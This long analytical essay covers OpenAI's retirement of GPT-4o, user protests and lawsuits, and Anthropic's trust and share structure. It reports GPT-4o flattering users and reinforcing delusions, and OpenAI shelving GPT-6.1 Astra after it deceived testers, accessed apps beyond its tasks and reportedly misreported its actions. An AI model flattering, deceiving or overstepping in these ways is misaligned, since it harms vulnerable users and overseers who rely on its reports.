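GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and most users immediately lost access to the older model. Many users protested during a question-and-answer session Altman held on Reddit. He soon agreed to let Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o while OpenAI tracked how many did. QbitAI's *Eight Months After Its Removal, the Campaign to Save GPT-4o Is Still Going* (2026, in Chinese) calls this the campaign's only victory. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

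Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. He called this a safety measure, but protesters started a new petition against the switching because they felt OpenAI was passing off another model as GPT-4o.

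On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's help pages, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

The January announcement said there were no changes "at this time" to the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. But OpenAI had already told developers in November that it would close chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that matched the model in ChatGPT, on February 17. In March 2025 it had talked about turning an updated version of that model into a fixed one, but Wu found that it never did. A subscriber who moved to the API after February to keep using GPT-4o therefore got a version from 2024, which could behave differently from the one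 they had used in ChatGPT.

The table gives the main closing dates from OpenAI's schedule for developers, an older copy of it (OpenAI's *Deprecations*) and the January announcement. The October 2026 date comes from an email to developers reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

| What closes | Notice given | Closing date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| API version matching ChatGPT | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 3 months |
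| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| First API version, from May 2024 | About April 2026 | October 23, 2026 | About 6 months |
| API versions from August and November 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| Audio and real-time versions | July 20, 2026 | January 20, 2027 | 6 months |
| Main transcription versions | August 26, 2026 | February 26, 2027 | 6 months |

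Altman, the chief executive, had promised GPT-4o's users "plenty of notice" but never said how long that was, so fifteen days did not break a definite promise, though few customers would call it plenty. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers longer notice for two other models, 90 days before retiring o3 and 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5.

OpenAI makes a more exact promise to developers of at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The last two main versions of GPT-4o got three months, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason. A newly discovered safety problem seems unlikely, because GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini close on the same day with the same notice. More probably, OpenAI didn't follow its own policy.

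### OpenAI's reasons

In January OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and liked GPT-4o's conversational warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more help with creative work and more control over tone. According to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people used.

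ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could easily mean several hundred thousand people. A petition of February 2 also objected that free users could not select GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT kept moving subscribers to GPT-5 unless they switched back by hand. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, so the correction doesn't defeat OpenAI's argument. The share of subscribers who used GPT-4o at least once a month would have been a better measure of how many people would miss it, but the announcement did not give that figure.

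OpenAI did not say what GPT-4o cost to run. An old model takes up chips and engineers' time even when few people use it, and OpenAI had better uses for both. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes this argument more openly, stating that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

The cost of keeping an old model running is a reason to charge more for it as well as to close it. OpenAI tells developers that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. In its January announcement, it made no comparable offer to ChatGPT subscribers. Some would surely have paid extra, though perhaps not enough of them to cover the cost.

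Developers had more practical complaints. In its 2026 email, OpenAI said that closing old models would "improve reliability and simplify model selection". One developer replied in the forum thread that it did the opposite for people who had relied on the same model for years. Many developers had also fine-tuned their models by training them further on their own examples, and the fine-tuned versions close along with the originals. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for the last versions of GPT-4o, is cheaper per token, the unit of text by which OpenAI charges. But it reasons before answering by default, which Digital Matters warns can raise the total bill, slow answers and break older software.

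### What the protesters wanted

Two studies have examined the posts that protesters published on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The first, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers the 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published from August 6 to 14, 2025, when GPT-4o first disappeared and came back. Two researchers read every post, developed a set of categories and then applied them to all the posts.

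About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6% did both, and most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A creative professional called losing the model without notice a huge blow to business.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people more likely to protest in the language of rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used that language, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as saying OpenAI had "forced" the change on them. Complaints about lost choice were not clearly linked to expressions of grief. The link between lost choice and rights language is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the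 percentages suggest. A computer counted words from prepared lists, and someone who writes that a company "forced" something on them is likely to be the sort of person who also writes about rights.

Wu gathered a much larger sample of 61,846 original posts, published in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used the AI model GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Users made specific demands in 27,560 of the posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21% they objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as the switching in emotional conversations. The percentages overlap because a post could contain several demands.

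Wu's figures suggest that many protesters were angry about how OpenAI had treated them, not only about losing the model. The exact ranking is uncertain, however. In a check on 200 posts, labels from one human coder and several AI models matched fairly well on people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o, but Wu had not yet run the same check on their demands.

Neither study measures what the typical GPT-4o user thought, since people who post under a campaign's hashtag are its most committed supporters. The accounts in Wu's study averaged nearly ten posts each. The main petition to keep GPT-4o reached more people, with 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. It began in April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model.

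Some protesters objected on grounds of accessibility. QbitAI, citing Forbes, describes autistic users who relied on GPT-4o to sort out their emotions and put their thoughts into words. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* also mentions the concern. For these users, a change in the model's manner may matter as much as a loss of ability, so a model that scores higher on tests could still serve them worse. It is unclear how many people were in this position. Wu's study gives no separate figure because it counts accessibility within a broader category of arguments about public value.

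### Flattery and the lawsuits

The warmth that people valued in GPT-4o bordered on a serious fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost anything users told it, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later and admitted that the responses had been insincere and too supportive. In a later statement about ChatGPT's safety, it said that GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

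A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote in November 2025 that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. VentureBeat reported a fuller argument that training on people's approval had made GPT-4o prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions, and that the passion of the campaign to save it was a sign of the problem.

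How GPT-4o affected its users is better evidence of whether it was good for them than how hard they fought to keep it. People can become attached to something that harms them, but if every defence of the model counts as evidence against it, nothing its users say could count in its favour. Someone who depended on it for work, or who found it easier to talk to than its successors, might be right about what was good for them.

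Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed together in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide named Altman personally as a defendant. They allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its launch. The seven November suits also name him.

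To hold Altman personally liable for the company's products, the plaintiffs have to show that he took part in the wrongful conduct himself, not just that he ran the company. The allegation about testing is therefore very important to their case against him. It also gives their lawyers a reason to ask for his messages about the launch, much as Musk's lawyers obtained the records of Altman's dismissal.

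State attorneys general then began an inquiry into ChatGPT in June 2026, the same month Florida sued OpenAI. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

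Legal risk may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o, but the company did not mention this risk in January. It had good reason not to, because the families' lawyers would have quoted any statement that the model was unsafe. Such a statement would also have been awkward because OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o for another eleven months to developers, who can build companion apps with it.

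### The request for an archive

As the campaign failed to get GPT-4o back, some of its supporters began asking for less. In the petition of February 2, they asked OpenAI to release the model's weights for non-commercial research. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with several hundred paper cranes. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that would allow almost any use. If OpenAI could not yet decide, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete the weights.

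In the latest proposal, on October 7, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data, internal tools or training methods. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish and keeping the recipe. OpenAI would not have to pay to run the model, so serving costs would no longer be an objection. BlueBeba also asked why a model obsolete enough to retire is too valuable to give away.

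Another argument for a release is that researchers could repeat published experiments on GPT-4o and study how it came to flatter people, which will become difficult once the last version closes. A further argument is that the weights would add little to what a hacker could do, because developers can already download more capable models. The July coalition cited OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report that rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action.

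But the same report rated persuasion higher, at the low end of medium, and the harms alleged in court have much more to do with persuasion than with hacking. The report also predates the March 2025 version that the coalition wants. A low rating for one version is weak evidence about a later one, particularly since OpenAI had to withdraw an update over its flattery a month after the March version.

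The most serious objection to releasing the weights is that OpenAI could never take them back. Anybody could run GPT-4o without ChatGPT's safeguards, or train it to be even more flattering and sell it as a companion to lonely people. OpenAI would have released it while defending itself against claims that the model contributed to deaths. BlueBeba's comparison with a dish also understates what competitors could learn, because weights reveal a model's design and a rival could use its answers to train another model. A model can therefore be too old to be worth serving and still contain things a company wants to keep secret.

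OpenAI has not responded to the campaign, according to QbitAI, so these objections are not necessarily its own. They justify refusing to release the weights publicly, but not refusing to promise to keep a copy. Storing one model costs a company of OpenAI's size very little, and OpenAI could let approved researchers use the weights on its own computers. That would not help people who want their companion back, who are probably most of the movement. The February petition for the weights had 472 signatures in October, about a fiftieth as many as the petition to keep GPT-4o available. Only 976 of the posts in Wu's study asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

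### Who decided

OpenAI signed the retirement announcement as a company and did not attribute the decision to any executive. It described no role for the board, a committee or the nonprofit in the announcement or in its notices to developers. Altman announced the August 2025 reversal and Turley defended switching between models, which suggests that managers handled the whole matter.

This would be normal, because OpenAI retires models so often that a board voting on each one would have little time for anything else. GPT-4o was unusual because both keeping it and removing it could plausibly hurt people. The directors' safety duties and the safety committee's power over releases were not obviously meant to cover a model already in use that some people depend on and others blame for deaths. OpenAI attributed the retirement to usage and better replacements, neither of which was a reason for the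 board or the committee to act.

Users had no formal say, but in August 2025 they got OpenAI to reverse its decision within days. In February 2026 they failed, even though they were posting more than at any other time in Wu's study. The most likely reason is that far fewer customers were affected the second time. In August all ChatGPT users had just received a new default model, many disliked it, and OpenAI risked losing many subscribers. By February most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and those who still chose GPT-4o could do little damage to OpenAI's revenue by cancelling.

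### How Anthropic retires models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it has used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and about any preferences it has for future models. Anthropic said it would record the answers but did not commit to acting on them. It had already tried such an interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6.

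Anthropic has gone beyond these promises at least once. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it let paying users keep using the model. In the interview, Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later Anthropic set up a blog for it. It is an open question whether a language model has wishes in any sense that matters, but taking this one seriously required very little of Anthropic.

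Anthropic's promise to keep the weights is roughly what GPT-4o's supporters asked OpenAI for in July as a last resort. It does not guarantee that anyone outside Anthropic can use an old model, and keeping one popular model available is no evidence that Anthropic would do the same for the next ten. The promise is also voluntary, and Anthropic's managers could probably change it without asking users. Still, it spares people the fear that a model is gone for good, and Anthropic could bring one back if running old models becomes cheap.

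### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decides which models never reach the public. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

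These faults would matter especially in a model meant to work for long periods without supervision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. A badly booked trip is much harder to correct if the assistant also opens accounts nobody asked for and then misreports what it did.

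It is not publicly known who made the decision. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it, but could have made it, recommended it or only announced it. The safety committee, which had asked OpenAI to delay two earlier releases, may also have been involved. If it was, OpenAI missed a good opportunity, by not disclosing this, to answer critics who doubt that the nonprofit has any real control.

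OpenAI gave a more specific explanation here than it did for GPT-4o, because Jain described what the model had done wrong. But the public heard about it only after a newspaper had the story, and her description was too general for outsiders to tell how often the model had deceived its testers or how far it fell short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published the day that model was released, had at least stated which danger threshold the model had reached and what protections OpenAI had added.

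There is still good reason to believe Jain's explanation. OpenAI gave up a flagship product just before its launch, while competitors were releasing models every few weeks, and admitting to deceptive behaviour was embarrassing. A company wanting an excuse could have blamed a technical delay. OpenAI's schedule for developers also recommends two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, as replacements for older ones, so the company did not abandon the whole line.

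Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection holds even if OpenAI was right about this model. Its managers could have released the model after seeing the same test results, and unless somebody leaked those results, the public could not have known there was a decision to make.

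## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, tried to give their company an outside check on its managers. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and planned for it to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. In 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also gave the founders enough votes to win almost any other shareholder election.

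The listing followed in November. According to SmartAsset, the offering included 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Buyers paid around $81 billion for roughly 5% of Anthropic, but the company warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on, Lichtenberg reported.

### Five classes of shares

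Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, describes five classes of common stock. In the table below, the "general vote" covers what shareholders normally decide, including electing any director the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
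| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

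A pension fund that bought 10% of the Class A shares would hold 4.99% of the general vote, because those shares together carry 49.9%. It could vote on only three of the board's seven seats, because it would have no say over the four filled by the trust's directors. Even an investor who bought every Class A share would lose a general vote to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%.

According to Lichtenberg, the founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. Suppose holders of 70% of the Class A shares support a proposal. If the founders agree to vote against it, the supporters have only 34.9% of the general vote and lose. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. In that case, the pension fund's 10% of Class A counts as 10% of the general vote.

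With seven founders, four presumably have to agree. If the rule counts only the remaining members, that number could fall as founders leave, until two of the last three could direct 50.1% of the vote.

The Class F share ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board would also split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders. An investor who wanted to change Anthropic's direction might need three years to replace three directors, and the directors chosen by the trust would still be the majority.

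### Directors and trustees

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an author who posts as loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director before the listing. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and probably Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but nobody else had a seat to fill. The trust's fourth seat was empty in early October. Since the listing, the founders have had enough votes to decide who fills the three seats the trust does not control.

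Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust's appointees at least supervise the subject the trust exists to address. The nominations committee is less independent. Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the board, and it used the exemption for such companies to give Daniela Amodei a seat on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore allows a manager to help choose board candidates, although the founders created the trust as a check on management.

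The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees in 2023. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the trust's rules may set other conditions on who can serve.

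Anthropic describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its current members are strong in the last three areas, but none has made a career in AI safety research. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has questioned whether the trustees know enough about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Fontaine probably know more than most AI researchers about how institutions fail under pressure, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a safety test was any good.

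### How to change or end the trust

The trust's power over the board has no end date. Under the charter in force just before the listing, Anthropic could convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. On that reading, shareholders could not use the charter to take the share away without the trust's consent.

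*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains the original rules. One way to amend the trust was by a supermajority vote of stockholders, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) called it a "kill switch". They thought it made Anthropic a safer investment than OpenAI, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them are likely to back down before a dispute goes too far.

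Fried repeated the argument in June, just after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, in an interview with Gioino (2026) for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The share structure Anthropic disclosed in the autumn made that headline largely out of date, because the public cannot win a general vote against the founders and so Wall Street has no veto of its own. Mowshowitz concluded from the full prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees.

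This presumably explains why Anthropic created Class E shares, which give their holders no financial rights and a vote only on limited matters. The founders cannot abolish the trust's power on their own, which is a real protection. But the trustees now have to worry about the company's leaders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to oversee.

If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not vote them out, because the Class F share gives the founders no say over those seats. They could, however, ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could reverse a dismissal by voting and keep their jobs. Even a very high voting threshold might not protect the trust's decision, since over 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's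 return.

However, employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might side with the trust. The rule therefore works best when the founders want something their staff think is wrong, and worst when the trustees want something unpopular.

Anthropic has also prepared for the Class T share to disappear or pass to somebody who does not share its mission. KSL reported that directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions offer limited protection, because the law on public benefit corporations lets directors choose almost any reasonable balance between profit and purpose.

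In early October the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors. Loops argued that Anthropic should publish both because the public has an interest in who governs powerful AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust as opaque, but said it could stop company decisions.

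That power depends partly on knowing about a decision in time. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. The later charter also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model. Five days is very little time for trustees with demanding jobs elsewhere to understand a deal, take legal advice and instruct their directors.

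### The founders' stakes and their pledge

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and together own around a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also received nearly $18 million in pay for 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a republished Reuters article. A ten-cent rise in the share price would add about $24 million to the value of his shares.

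The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At $83 a share, they would give away about $112 billion in total and keep about $4 billion each. The seven founders would then own about 2% of the company but still cast 50.1% of the general vote, because the Class F share does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say over that share.

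Investors usually dislike this kind of gap because the people in charge bear so little of the financial cost of their mistakes. Anthropic's reasonable answer is that the Class F share removes a good excuse for founders to put off giving their stock to charity, since under an ordinary share structure they would lose their votes along with the stock.

The pledge probably weakens the founders' personal interest in profit but does not remove it. A founder who expects to keep $4 billion can still care a great deal about whether it becomes $8 billion. The founder would also expect the other four-fifths to do more good if the share price rose before it was donated. A founder who expects the donation to save lives could even see raising the price as a moral duty. Anthropic has given itself a similar incentive by putting 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into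 its own Public Benefit Fund.

### Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it computing power. Amazon is its main cloud provider, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put Amazon's total investment commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depended on milestones. In a May announcement published by the Singaporean investment fund GIC (2026), Anthropic described agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five using chips from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI competes with it.

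Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote on directors, mergers or the trust. The law gives them a vote in some cases, such as a change to the charter that would make their class of shares worse. They also cannot gain votes by converting the shares, because conversion generally happens only when they sell to an unaffiliated buyer.

They have more influence through contracts. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the amount still available to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. In this respect the purchase made Anthropic more independent, because Google can no longer withhold the money it has paid.

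Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on November 20. It already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to lend it money towards the cost, so it can now earn from the equipment, the interest and the shares. Its stake is less than 0.1% of the company, too small to decide anything. But Broadcom benefits in all three roles if Anthropic keeps growing and buying computers, so it would have reason to object if the board stopped training new models for six months.

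The size of Anthropic's computing commitments matters more than any supplier's vote. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and counted $131 billion on hand before the listing. Zinner reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the accompanying private sale. Together, these two sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from future revenue or further fundraising.

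Anthropic could probably still afford a short pause, because its existing models would keep earning money and it has a great deal of cash. A pause of several years would be much harder, because it has contracted for computing capacity that makes sense only if its sales keep rising fast. Neither the founders nor the trust can cancel those contracts by voting.

### The trust's record

In 2024 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July and three, a majority, in November, according to the 2024 critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 14, 2026, seventeen months after the planned date, when Narasimhan joined a board that had grown to seven. The trust may have had the right to fill more seats earlier, in which case its trustees delayed using their most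 important power.

The trust's board majority lasted seven weeks at most. Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent and one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The board was then split evenly between three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If Razavi voted with the Amodeis, Dario Amodei could carry a decision that all of the trust's directors opposed. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing a replacement for Kreps.

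The trust has had trouble filling seats too. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had become a trustee. He was no longer a trustee by October, and only three of the five seats were filled until Stubbs joined that month. A trustee who serves for less than a year has little time to learn how the company works, let alone to recognise when its managers are leaving something out.

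According to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai), the trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive safety briefings. If they use these powers, they will be better able to learn things for themselves than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, when the directors depended mostly on managers they had stopped trusting.

Under an earlier charter, the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust could not approve certain matters on their own, even when all four had seats. Those matters, which Anthropic listed in a private agreement, needed approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the directors, which means five on a board of seven. Anthropic had removed this rule from its charter by the time of its stock market listing.

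The clearest test so far came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind the dangers of its models, whatever its competitors did. The commitment had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics cited the decision in a public statement in November that called the company unsafe.

Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors decided and the trustees could advise but not veto. The trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors in February, because they did not gain a majority until seven weeks later. If Anthropic had kept to the timetable from 2024, they would have had a majority for fifteen months by then.

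The trust's directors later had a chance to reverse the decision, but the commitment was not restored. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow its development unilaterally, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. The trustees may well have agreed with management. One honest argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its competitors carry on. Another, from Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, is that a fixed limit tempts a company to misreport how close it is to reaching it.

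The February decision shows that Anthropic could give up its best-known safety promise without any visible resistance from the trust it had created to protect its mission. This does not prove that the trust is powerless, but the episode would be more reassuring if the trustees had published their own view, even if they supported the decision.

### The argument that profit wears such structures down

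*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicted that structures like Anthropic's would fail. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the way listed companies gradually abandon social commitments. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Governments cannot make companies pay for all the harm they cause, and preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it, so it matters whether companies restrain themselves.
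- Shareholders care about a harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.
- At a company with many owners, a single vote almost never changes the result, so hardly any shareholder feels responsible.
- A bidder who plans to run the company more harmfully can make more money from it and offer a higher price. Shareholders accept, including many who would have preferred the company to stay as it was.
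- Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the more profitable and more harmful strategy before a bidder appears.
- Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so they drift even when no bidder exists.

Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100 and a careless bidder offers $120. A shareholder with 50 of the several million shares would gain $1,000 by selling, and their choice would almost certainly not affect whether the takeover succeeds. A decent person could sell without much guilt. If every shareholder reasons this way, the bidder wins even though most of them disapprove of its plan.

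Anthropic has blocked most of this route. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no influence over the trust's directors. The directors need not fear a takeover, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law gives them no excuse for considering only the share price. Hart and Zingales suggested similar remedies, including charter commitments, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Their reasoning also gives some support to the Class F share, because founders whose votes decide the outcome can hardly avoid feeling responsible for it.

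The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. It introduces the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others whom a company needs and who have a large stake in its future profits. AI companies depend unusually heavily on a few skilled researchers and on the computing power of large technology firms. These groups can push a company towards profit without casting a vote, by threatening to leave or to withhold what they supply. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used similar pressure to bring Altman back.

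This argument fits Anthropic's position after the listing well. Amazon, Google and Broadcom supply the computers and own shares, and employees paid partly in stock also have a new vote. But it is doubtful that these employees will mostly pursue profit, as the argument assumes. Money does not explain everything OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and researchers who can easily find work elsewhere can also press a company to be more careful.

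Competition may be a stronger force than shareholders or superstakeholders. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment while it was a private company that nobody could take over. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this will feel pressure to hurry even if every owner, supplier and employee would be happy with smaller profits, and the trust can do little about what OpenAI and Google build.

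Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which people whom investors cannot remove do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

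Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who tried to remove Altman nearly destroyed the company and left him more secure. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, but Fried and Reiter know of no others in which investors could not dismiss guardians with a sharply conflicting mission. Their account still gives Anthropic a good reason to let somebody overrule the trust. They also accept that trustees who can lose their power are more likely to do too little.

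### Anthropic's case for its structure

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They built the company around the idea that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and outside investors have no particular reason to share that view. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic presents the trust as a way to align its governance with that mission, through trustees who do not gain financially from the directors they choose.

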